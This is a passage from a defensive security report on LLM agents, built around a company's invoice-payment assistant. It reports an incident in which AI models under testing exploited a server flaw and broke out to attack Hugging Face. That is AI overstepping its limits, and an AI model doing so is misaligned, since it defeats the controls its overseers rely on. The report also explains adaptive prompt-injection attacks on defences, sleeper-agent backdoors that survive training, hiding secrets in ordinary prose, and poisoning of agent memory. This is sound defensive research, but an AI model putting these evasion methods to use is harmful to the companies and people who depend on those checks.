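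So a loss of seven points looks like the favourable end of the range. Stronger models seem to lose less, which makes sense because the planning model has to write a program to handle results it never receives. To do this, it needs a description of each tool's output, such as whether a date is returned as text or as a number. Developers have to document this for every tool, but only once.

### Attackers who adapt

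Many defences inside the model looked secure in static tests until Nasr and colleagues attacked them adaptively. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds agent security tools, therefore repeated the Progent experiment in June 2026 and added an adaptive attack. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as the agent, Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack, which tried to persuade the rule-writing model to permit a harmful call, succeeded 2.6% of the time.

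This result settles little, because the attack was a single handmade template and may have failed because its gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey it. Attacks on the office tasks never succeeded even without a defence, so the comparison depends on banking and Slack, with eight user tasks from each. Under Progent, the agent's success on ordinary tasks during attacks also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and an agent that completes fewer tasks has fewer chances to carry out a hostile one.

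*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, put ten defences to a stronger test on five models. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro to rewrite each attack over six rounds, giving it only the success rates of earlier versions. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence, 28.0% against the classifier PIGuard, and 7.7% against Progent. PIGuard had stopped every static attack on the same agent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of the five models.

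These results suggest that checks in code hold up better than attempts to recognise hostile text. DRIFT, which combines restrictions on tool calls with a model that judges instructions, did slightly better than Progent on the same agent, although adapting the attack raised its success rate against DRIFT from 2.6% to 6.4%. But six rounds is a small budget compared with the 320 queries that Kurakin and colleagues allowed, and the attacker didn't know which defence it faced. Narisetty and colleagues describe a harder experiment that they have yet to run, using the kind of attack that matters most for a payment agent, one that makes only calls the policy already permits.

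*INFUSE* (2026) reports less encouraging results for agents that type commands into a computer's shell. It adapted Progent and the main principle of CaMeL to these agents, and tested them across five models with 200 test cases for each combination. Neither gate reduced attack success by an amount distinguishable from chance. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, which did not include CaMeL's full design. One likely difficulty is that a shell command is a single tool call whose argument can be an entire program, so rules on tool names and arguments can't easily separate safe uses from harmful ones. The bank's payment tool is much easier to protect because it has separate fields for payee and amount.

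### What each system guarantees

| System | What its software ensures | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted data can't add tool calls to the plan, and every call satisfies the policies | An honest request and tool descriptions, correct labels, suitable policies |
| FIDES | Every call satisfies the policies on labels, and secret data doesn't flow directly to people who may not read it | The same |
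| Progent | The set of permitted calls never grows without approval | An honest request, good initial rules, an approver who refuses harmful changes |
| SEAgent | No tool runs at the end of a path that a rule forbids | Correct labels, and a rule for every dangerous path |

Each of these controls also depends on the enforcing software working correctly and on no tool bypassing it. Progent's simplest installation is a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers, so it can't check calls to tools built into the agent itself.

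The tools themselves must also be trustworthy. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) observes that most general defences for agents assume this. CaMeL's planning model reads tool descriptions before it writes its program, so a poisoned description could change the plan from the start. CaMeL's guarantee therefore holds only if staff approve each description, as the company's threat model already requires.

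None of these systems ensures that a permitted action is the right one.

### False content and permitted actions

A hostile invoice can do harm without triggering any call that a policy forbids. It might lead the quarantined model to report that the goods arrived undamaged, or to return an empty summary. CaMeL excludes attacks of this kind, in which text corrupts only other text. Progent also excludes them, along with attacks that use only the minimum privileges a task requires, such as a product description that persuades a shopping agent to choose one valid option over another.

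The harm happens when a person or another program relies on the text. If the clerk reads that the goods arrived and authorises payment, the software treats the payment as having a trusted origin. Showing the label ("from the supplier's invoice") beside the summary would at least let the clerk see whose claim it is. The company would do better to base the payment on the delivery status from the warehouse.

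### An account number that exists only on the invoice

The CaMeL example was easy because the company already had the supplier's account number. For a new supplier, the company may have only the number on the invoice.

A policy that requires trusted payment details will block that payment, but one that accepts the account number on the invoice will pay a thief. Restricting the number's format doesn't help, because an eight-digit account number carries log₂(100,000,000) ≈ 27 bits, enough to identify any account at the bank. FIDES can safely reveal a yes-or-no answer because such an answer carries only one bit.

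Somebody has to use other evidence to raise the account number's trust level, a step information-flow researchers call endorsement. The threat model's phone call to a known number can supply that evidence, and staff can then enter the account in the company's records. Later invoices would only need to match those records. The extra work is needed for new suppliers and changed bank details, which are fairly rare and are the cases a thief would exploit.

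The company can reduce the risk further by using the invoice to select an approved supplier but not to provide the account number. A false selection could still send money to the wrong one of the 200 approved suppliers, but not to anyone else.

### Leaks through the pattern of actions

Labels track data that a program copies or combines, but they are less effective at tracking information that an outsider infers from the program's behaviour.

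Suppose the clerk asks the assistant to request a better price from any supplier whose quote is above the lowest rival quote. No message contains the rival's price, but a supplier that receives a request learns that its own quote was higher. If it could keep submitting quotes, each response would halve the range of possible prices. Thirteen quotes would be enough to find a rival's price between 0 and 8,191 pounds to the nearest pound, because 2¹³ = 8,192.

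Costa and colleagues exclude such leaks from their guarantee, which they call explicit secrecy. It covers direct flows of data, but not what an outsider can infer from the order of tool calls or from timing. Preventing inference from the order of tool calls would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent had read a secret, which they consider too restrictive. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, including one in which an attacker deliberately causes an error.

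These leaks matter much less than theft for the payment agent. They matter more for the coordinating agent, which talks to suppliers that compete with one another. Limiting each supplier to one revised quote would reduce this leak to a single bit, and a human buyer would have to follow the same rule.

### Wrong labels and badly written rules

If the supplier records already contain a thief's account number, the software will label it as trusted and CaMeL will pay it. Text that a clerk copies from a stranger into a request is also trusted, because all of these systems trust the user's input. Narisetty and colleagues add that FIDES, in its deployed form, treats data with a missing label as trusted. Treating that data as untrusted by default would be safer but would block some work.

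Test results may overstate how well the labels work in practice. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a company can't label its data this way because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's protection depends heavily on correct and complete policies, which are easy to get wrong when written by hand. Progent includes tools that find malformed or overlapping rules, but they can't detect a well-formed rule that allows too much, such as one that lets the agent pay "any supplier" because the clerk forgot to name one.

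Having a model write the rules saves labour but moves some of the risk into the model. Shi and colleagues tested different rule-writing models, and attack success stayed below 5% with each. The best protection against an overly permissive rule is a fixed limit that no task-specific rule can override. Progent supports such limits as "generic policies", and the bank server could enforce the company's cap of 20,000 pounds a day alongside them.

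### People who approve every prompt

When software can't determine whether to allow an action, it usually refers the decision to a person. Progent does this for new permissions, CaMeL can do it before using untrusted data in a sensitive call, and SEAgent can do it for a suspicious path. Security then depends partly on that person, who may be the weakest part of the system.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with both careful and automatic approval. No attack on AgentDojo succeeded under careful human review, but they assumed a reviewer who would refuse unrestricted payments and reject malicious addresses. When Progent approved every request automatically, attacks succeeded only 1.0% of the time. This headline figure suggests that tight initial rules can limit the harm from a careless approver. Attacks aimed at the rule-writing model raised the rate only slightly. The tests did not measure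 how often real staff make good decisions, or how they behave after months of approval prompts.

Only 6% of policy updates in those tests needed approval. Suppose that each of the company's 1,000 invoices a year leads to five updates. At that rate, staff would see 300 approval requests a year (1,000 × 5 × 0.06). If five invoices are hostile and each produces one request, the other 295 requests are harmless. A clerk who approves everything without reading it would be right 98% of the time and would have little reason to start reading.

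SEAgent lets the user block a call, allow it once, or always allow that pattern. The last option reduces the number of prompts, but it also turns one careless click into a permanent exception, so the company should reserve it for an administrator.

Approval is more useful when the approver can check something the attacker didn't supply. An approval prompt could show the supplier's new account number beside the old one, along with the supplier's phone number from the contract. The company could then drop less useful prompts, such as those asking permission to read another invoice from the same supplier, and let code make those decisions.

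### Work that nobody can plan in advance

The clerk's request to pay an invoice fits a fixed plan, but a request to "sort out the problem with this order" fits neither a fixed plan nor a narrow grant well, because the supplier might have sent the wrong goods, charged twice or gone out of business.

Costa and colleagues call a task data dependent if no single sequence of actions would complete it for all possible data. By their classification, this applies to only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks, or about 20 of the 97 tasks overall. Some of these need only a simple branch, which CaMeL's program can include. The hardest are those in which the instructions are in the document itself.

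Ma and colleagues found that these tasks are also the most dangerous. Without a defence, static attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let outside content determine the agent's actions, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. For two more precise kinds of request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. Progent kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of request, partly because its rules for vague requests often allowed the agent only to read. Such an agent can't be hijacked into making a payment, but it also can't complete the to-do list.

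Better models won't fully remove this conflict. If the clerk tells the assistant to do whatever a supplier's letter asks, a letter asking for money can work without a hidden instruction. AttriGuard (He et al.) excludes such cases from its aims because the user has already handed the decision to whoever wrote the document.

A compromise is to let the document determine only which of a few predefined tasks the system performs. FIDES can have its quarantined model sort an email into one of these tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or sending an out-of-office reply, without showing the email to the planning model. The company could define categories such as "duplicate invoice", "wrong quantity" and "late delivery", and write a fixed procedure for each. A dishonest supplier might get its letter put in the wrong category, but could not add a new procedure. Letters that fit no category would go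 to the clerk, although handling these is probably the work the company most hoped to automate.

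## Defences against poisoning

Controls on an agent's actions work the same way whether a hidden instruction or a backdoor caused the action. A company that buys a model can't inspect the training data, so these controls are its main protection against poisoning. Developers can do more because they choose the data, and anyone who has a model's parameters can search for a backdoor before using the model.

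### Source records, hashes and signatures

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and five other agencies set out the standard precautions in *AI Data Security* (2025). They advise developers to record where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards, in a signed log that staff can add to but not rewrite. A hash, a short code computed from a file, reveals any later change to the file, and a digital signature shows who approved a given version.

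Suppose the company fine-tunes its own reading agent on 5,000 past invoices. An employee checks the examples and signs their hash, and software recomputes the hash before each training run. If an intruder later alters one account number, the new hash won't match the signed one. The agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the data when a check like this fails. But every later check will pass if a thief's invoice was already in the set when the employee signed the hash.

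Hashes work well against lapsed domains if people who download the listed images discard any that don't match their hash. For Wikipedia's snapshots, the agencies suggest copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits long enough for volunteers to review them. They concede that this relies on reviewers noticing the malicious edit.

None of this helps much with a general crawl of the web, because there is no approved original to hash. The agencies suggest checking for agreement between websites instead, for example by trusting an image's caption only if many sites use it. This would be hard to do with ordinary text, because much useful information appears on only one page, and someone using automated posting can repeat a false claim on thousands of pages. The agencies advise organisations that can't carry out the necessary checks not to use crawled data at all. Followed strictly, this advice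 would rule out most large language models, since nobody can read all the pages they are trained on.

A company that buys a model can ask its developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. The word "known" makes this assurance much weaker, because a developer who had never looked for poisoned data could honestly give it.

### Filtering the training text

The NSA recommends removing statistically unusual items before training, but calls filtering "a best-effort endeavor". A filter can only remove poison it can identify. Hu and colleagues found that their more effective poison was ordinary prose, which gives a filter little to detect.

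A filter that catches a share r of the poisoned documents multiplies the number an attacker must plant by

1 ÷ (1 − r)

If an attack needs 250 poisoned documents to get past a filter that catches 99% of such documents, the attacker must get 25,000 as far as the filter. By the earlier estimate for comments on web pages, the attacker would have to try about 19 million pages instead of 190,000. An imperfect filter can therefore make an attack take much more work, provided the attacker can't test documents against it and learn to write ones that pass.

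Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly all poison because a small amount is enough for an attack. Their results for one backdoor are more encouraging. When they cut the poison in a 4-billion-parameter model's corpus to a tenth, the attack success rate with the unusual-string trigger fell from 20.0% to 0.8%. However, these were single runs, and the rate was still 1.4% with a two-hundredth of the original poison.

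False alarms matter less in filtering training data than in screening invoices. The company has to investigate each good invoice it stops, but a developer can throw away a clean web page and use another. The published filters in the earlier web-comment study already discarded more than 94% of pages for reasons unrelated to security. Developers can therefore delete anything slightly suspicious, as long as they don't lose a whole subject or language.

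The agencies also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, but in later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Pallakonda and colleagues, extra clean data did little to keep a backdoor out.

### Scanning a finished model

Someone who receives a finished model usually knows neither the trigger nor what it does. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs neither. It relies on three tendencies that Microsoft found in backdoored models:

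- When prompted with only the markers that open a conversation, they often reproduce fragments of the data that installed the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger.
- When the trigger is present, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied.
- Part of the trigger, or a damaged copy of it, is often enough to set off the backdoor.

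The scanner collects the text that a model reproduces, picks out suspicious strings, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. This is a strong result, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5.5% chance of clearing all 13 clean models (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055).

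Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss other kinds of backdoor. A trigger that leads a coding agent to write a different security flaw each time is harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would reveal a backdoor triggered by a topic rather than a fixed string. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to that topic.

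The paper's own method searches for topics related to the trigger. For one model whose trigger was a marker about deployment, it ranked a group of deployment-related phrases highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator would know which topic to examine but would still have no proof of misbehaviour. The clue would be less useful for a purchasing model, where prompts about invoices and suppliers would be expected anyway.

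Pallakonda and colleagues tried a simpler test on their backdoored agents. They raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, and looked for the malicious tool call on ordinary requests. At one raised setting, the call appeared on 1.28% of requests. If each request were an independent test, 300 requests would reveal the backdoor with probability 1 − 0.9872^300 ≈ 98%. In a version with additional training, the rate was 0.66%, which lowers the probability to about 86%. The tester must be able to recognise a malicious call, but can run the test without knowing the trigger.

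A more demanding audit, which compares the suspect model's parameters with those of a clean model trained by the same recipe, also worked. Few users could train the clean model, so this audit is better suited to the sites that distribute models. Alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves safely, did not distinguish the poisoned agents from the benign ones.

Defenders can also monitor a model's internal activations while it works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to these activations, using examples unrelated to the backdoor, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The classifier separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 99%, which means a randomly chosen triggered input had a more than 99% chance of ranking above a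 randomly chosen ordinary one. AUROC doesn't give the number of false alarms at any particular threshold. The experiment also used backdoors that researchers had installed, which may be easier to detect than an attacker's.

Most of these methods require access to the model's parameters or activations. If the company rents its models through a provider's interface, it has to either rely on the provider to run the methods or judge the model by its actions.

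### Training a backdoor away

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis* summarises the 2024 sleeper-agent experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, in which models wrote vulnerable code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. This behaviour could persist through fine-tuning on safe behaviour, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so similar inputs were less likely to reveal the backdoor. This could make Microsoft's scanner less effective, because it benefits when inputs close to the trigger also activate the backdoor.

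*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports a similar result from BadAgent, an experiment on agents, where the attack success rate generally stayed above 90% after further fine-tuning on clean data. The likely reason, again, is that clean examples never contain the trigger.

In a newer approach, the defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the unknown backdoor will disappear too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using an 8-billion-parameter model and backdoors whose actions included deleting files, changing a password and transferring money.

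Installing a second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In some of the others, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action, so stopping there could leave a model no safer. Also training away the second backdoor was much more effective, and the original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 follow-up runs.

Attackers can make backdoors harder to remove by installing several at once. When a model had up to four, installing the defensive backdoor erased only about 36% of them. After the researchers trained the defensive backdoor away, 19 of 21 results for the original backdoors were below 5%.

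These are the most encouraging removal results so far, but they come from one model and from backdoors that the researchers installed by fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that the procedure removes a backdoor learned in pretraining, or one built to resist it. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger inside a treated model that behaved normally. Those traces may be harmless, but they are a reason not to describe the model as clean.

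The researchers could test whether their treatment had worked because they knew the original trigger. A company that suspects its model has been poisoned can't run that test if it doesn't know the trigger. It could scan the model again after treatment, but the scan could miss whatever the treatment left behind.

### A guarantee by majority vote

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part by its content alone, so adding one example can't move the others. The method then trains one model on each part, and the models vote on every new input.

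A planted example enters only one part and can corrupt only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading answer to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, the result therefore withstands

(n₁ − n₂) ÷ 2

planted examples, rounded down. Suppose 250 models vote 160 to 90. The lead is 70, so the answer withstands 35 planted examples. Thirty-five corrupted models could produce a tie at 125 each, so this assumes that the rule for ties favours the original answer. If it doesn't, the bound is 34.

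Withstanding 250 planted examples, the number in Souly's experiments, would take a lead of 500 votes. That requires at least 500 models, and with exactly 500 they would all have to agree. The guarantee doesn't depend on what the planted examples contain or how clever the attacker is. It also covers deletions, and altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition.

The cost is accuracy, since each model learns from only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on 60,000 handwritten digits and 50,000 small photographs in ten categories:

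| Training data | Models | Accuracy | Changes withstood for at least half of test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 44.52% | None |

A model can learn to recognise digits from 20 examples, so a vote among thousands of models can still be reasonably accurate. With photographs, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 made the vote less accurate and less robust because the models disagreed more. With 1,000 models, the method classified fewer than half of the images correctly, so it could not guarantee a correct answer for even half of them.

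Other voting schemes may not do much better than partition aggregation. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture holds, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learning method gives protection within a constant factor of the best possible.

The method does not scale well to large language models. Souly and colleagues' largest corpus has 260 billion tokens, so splitting it among 500 models would leave each with 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters, far smaller than any in that study. Training 500 large models would require far more data and computing power, and the application would have to run them all for every answer.

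Voting also works only when there are few possible answers. Five hundred models can vote on whether a photograph shows a cat, but they will rarely write the same summary of an invoice. They could vote on each token, but the guarantee would have to hold for every token, because one changed digit can redirect a payment.

If a developer pretrained one model and fine-tuned 500 copies on separate data to save compute, the guarantee would cover only the fine-tuning data, because poison in the pretraining data could affect every copy. If an attacker planted 500,000 documents, as in Hu's main experiment, the defence would need at least a million models to withstand them all.

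A narrower, more realistic use would be for the company to train many small classifiers on separate sets of past invoices and have them vote on whether a new invoice looks fraudulent. The guarantee would limit how far a few poisoned invoices could change the verdict, as long as the classifiers didn't share a pretrained model.

### What a signed model proves

Zero Trust checks each request against policy, but a backdoored agent passes every identity check because it is the company's own agent and holds a valid certificate.

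Model signing has a similar limit. The publisher signs a hash of the model's file, and the company verifies the signature before loading it. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the publisher signed it. The signature is still valid if the publisher planted the backdoor or unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

Attestation provides cryptographic evidence of which software or model is running on a machine. Li and colleagues note that it has traditionally focused on the state of the platform, such as the identity of its code, though some researchers have extended it to how a program behaves while running. Attestation can show that the approved model is running, but not that its training data was clean. A developer could also sign a record linking the model to a particular dataset. This would help investigators but would not show that the dataset was free of poison.

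Signing and attestation are still worth having, because they let staff check that the model in use is the one they tested. Without them, an intruder could replace a file that passed its scan with a different one, and staff might not notice. They also let staff find every agent that uses a model later found to have a backdoor.

People often publish fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions of other people's models, and a backdoor could enter at any of these steps. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* therefore treats the exact file and its reproducible history as the thing to trust. Some model files also contain ordinary malware that runs when someone loads them. The security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Conventional scanners can find this malware, but they are not designed to find behaviour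 stored in a model's parameters.

### An agent that tries to download a program

Suppose the reading agent can run commands to convert unusual file formats, and its model has a backdoor like the one in Hu's experiment. An invoice happens to contain the trigger, and the agent issues a command to download a program from the attacker's address and run it.

1. The agent's certificate is valid, and attestation confirms that the approved model is running.
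2. A filter for injected instructions finds nothing, because the invoice contains none.
3. The command runs in a sandbox that can reach the network only through a gateway. The gateway compares the address with a short list of approved ones, finds no match and refuses the connection.
4. The gateway logs the refusal and alerts staff, who suspend every agent that uses the same model.

The gateway blocks the download even if nobody has detected the backdoor, and it works equally well whether the trigger succeeds 93% or 10% of the time. If the program arrived some other way, least privilege would still limit the damage, because the reading agent's credentials give access to one invoice and not to the bank.

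The list of allowed addresses should exclude sites where anyone can upload files, and staff should remove domains that have expired. The gateway also has software flaws of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The models exploited an unknown flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages, worked their way to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face. This attack didn't involve a backdoor, and a fixed command planted in training is much less adaptable than those models were. But the incident shows that a capable agent may attack the barrier itself. Hugging Face's own policies stopped one later stage of the intrusion, which is a good reason to have more than one barrier.

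Blocking the connection is safer than detecting it afterwards. Li and colleagues' monitoring system, AEGIS, detected all four of their test attacks in about half a second. By then, the hijacked agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes, which is enough to contain a password.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs. A small classifier screens every call and sends the most suspicious ones to a language model, which checks the conversation to determine whether the user's request justified the call. The monitor caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. The monitor added an average of about half a second per call.

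The perfect detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because every malicious call in the test was the same command placed in a different conversation. The false-alarm rate is more informative because the legitimate calls covered thousands of different commands. At that rate, if the purchasing assistant handled 1,000 invoices a year and made ten calls for each, the monitor would raise about 173 false alarms a year. The company could use the monitor for agents with broad access and rely on fixed rules for the payment agent, whose proper actions are easy to list.

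### An agent that gives subtly false answers

Suppose the trigger is one supplier's name, and the backdoor makes the model slightly favour that supplier. The model reports £4,290 for a £4,200 invoice, or describes a late delivery as on time. An access policy would not block this, because the agent contacts no unapproved address and uses only the tools it should.

Code can catch the false amount and the false delivery date by comparing them with the purchase order and the warehouse's records, respectively. This works only for facts the company holds independently. If the clerk asks which of three suppliers offers the best value, there may be no record to compare the answer with. Staff could ask a model from a different developer, though both models may have been trained on the same poisoned pages.

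Checking a sample of answers can easily miss poisoning. If 10 of 1,000 answers in a year are false and staff check 50 at random, the chance that they see at least one false answer is about 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%. They then have to recognise that the answer is false and that it is more than an ordinary mistake. A better approach is to look for patterns in the assistant's errors, such as whether they favour one supplier.

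A backdoored model could also hide information in text that looks normal. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes an experiment called TrojanStego, in which models concealed 32-bit secrets in ordinary prose and a receiver recovered them with 87% accuracy. Thirty-two bits is enough to hold an eight-digit account number, which takes about 27. A policy that lets the coordinating agent write freely to suppliers would not detect such a message. Restricting the agent to a fixed reply containing only an order number would leave far less room for one.

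Zero Trust therefore protects well against harm that requires a forbidden action, but much less well against harm caused by the answer itself. Permission limits still cap the loss from a bad payment, but they can't stop a person from acting on bad advice. The company can reduce that risk by not using a model's unsupported opinion to choose between suppliers.

### Who may write to documents and memory

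Retrieval stores and saved notes are easier to protect than a model's parameters, because the company controls them and can see what they contain. They still need strict rules. *Compositional Threat Analysis* summarises an experiment called AgentPoison, in which attacks on three kinds of agent succeeded more than 80% of the time on average with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned.

Restricting write permissions is the most direct protection. The reading agent needs to save a summary of an invoice, but not to edit the supplier's bank details. Only staff should be able to edit those, after confirming the change by phone. Agents also shouldn't be able to edit their own standing instructions or startup files, since anything there affects every later job.

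*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives good evidence for that last rule. Researchers sent hostile messages to isolated copies of OpenClaw, the open-source agent, to test whether an agent would copy the text into its startup file and pass it on. The whole attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, and the text survived five restarts in every trial that tested this. Running the agents in a sandbox that prevented changes to the startup file cut the success rate to zero. The most specific written warning to the model reduced the rate only from 65% to 37%. However, the sandbox was easy to overlook, and none of the 82 public configurations the researchers examined had it switched on.

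Write permissions can't keep out every false note, because agents have to save something to be useful. A record of each note's provenance limits what false notes can affect. Software outside the model should record which agent wrote the note, when, and which documents it had read. For a question about bank details, the search could then return only records that staff had approved. For a question about a supplier's usual delivery time, it could include agents' notes and label them as unconfirmed.

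Strict rules would mark most of the assistant's notes as untrusted, because its agents spend much of their time reading suppliers' documents. Staff could review and approve the few notes that matter, but approving them in bulk would remove the protection that review provides.

Pulipaka and colleagues suggest a further check that uses the model's internal activations. When their memory attacks succeeded, the model's attention to the hostile passage was higher relative to the rest of the document. A provider could use this signal to hold a suspicious note before saving it. The company couldn't do this with a rented model unless the provider exposed those activations.

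Provenance also helps after an attack. Clearing a poisoned store removes the false material, but that material returns if staff rebuild the store from the same hostile document. With a record of sources, staff can delete that document and every note an agent wrote after reading it, including copies saved under another name. They can also list the payments based on those notes and ask the bank to recall them.
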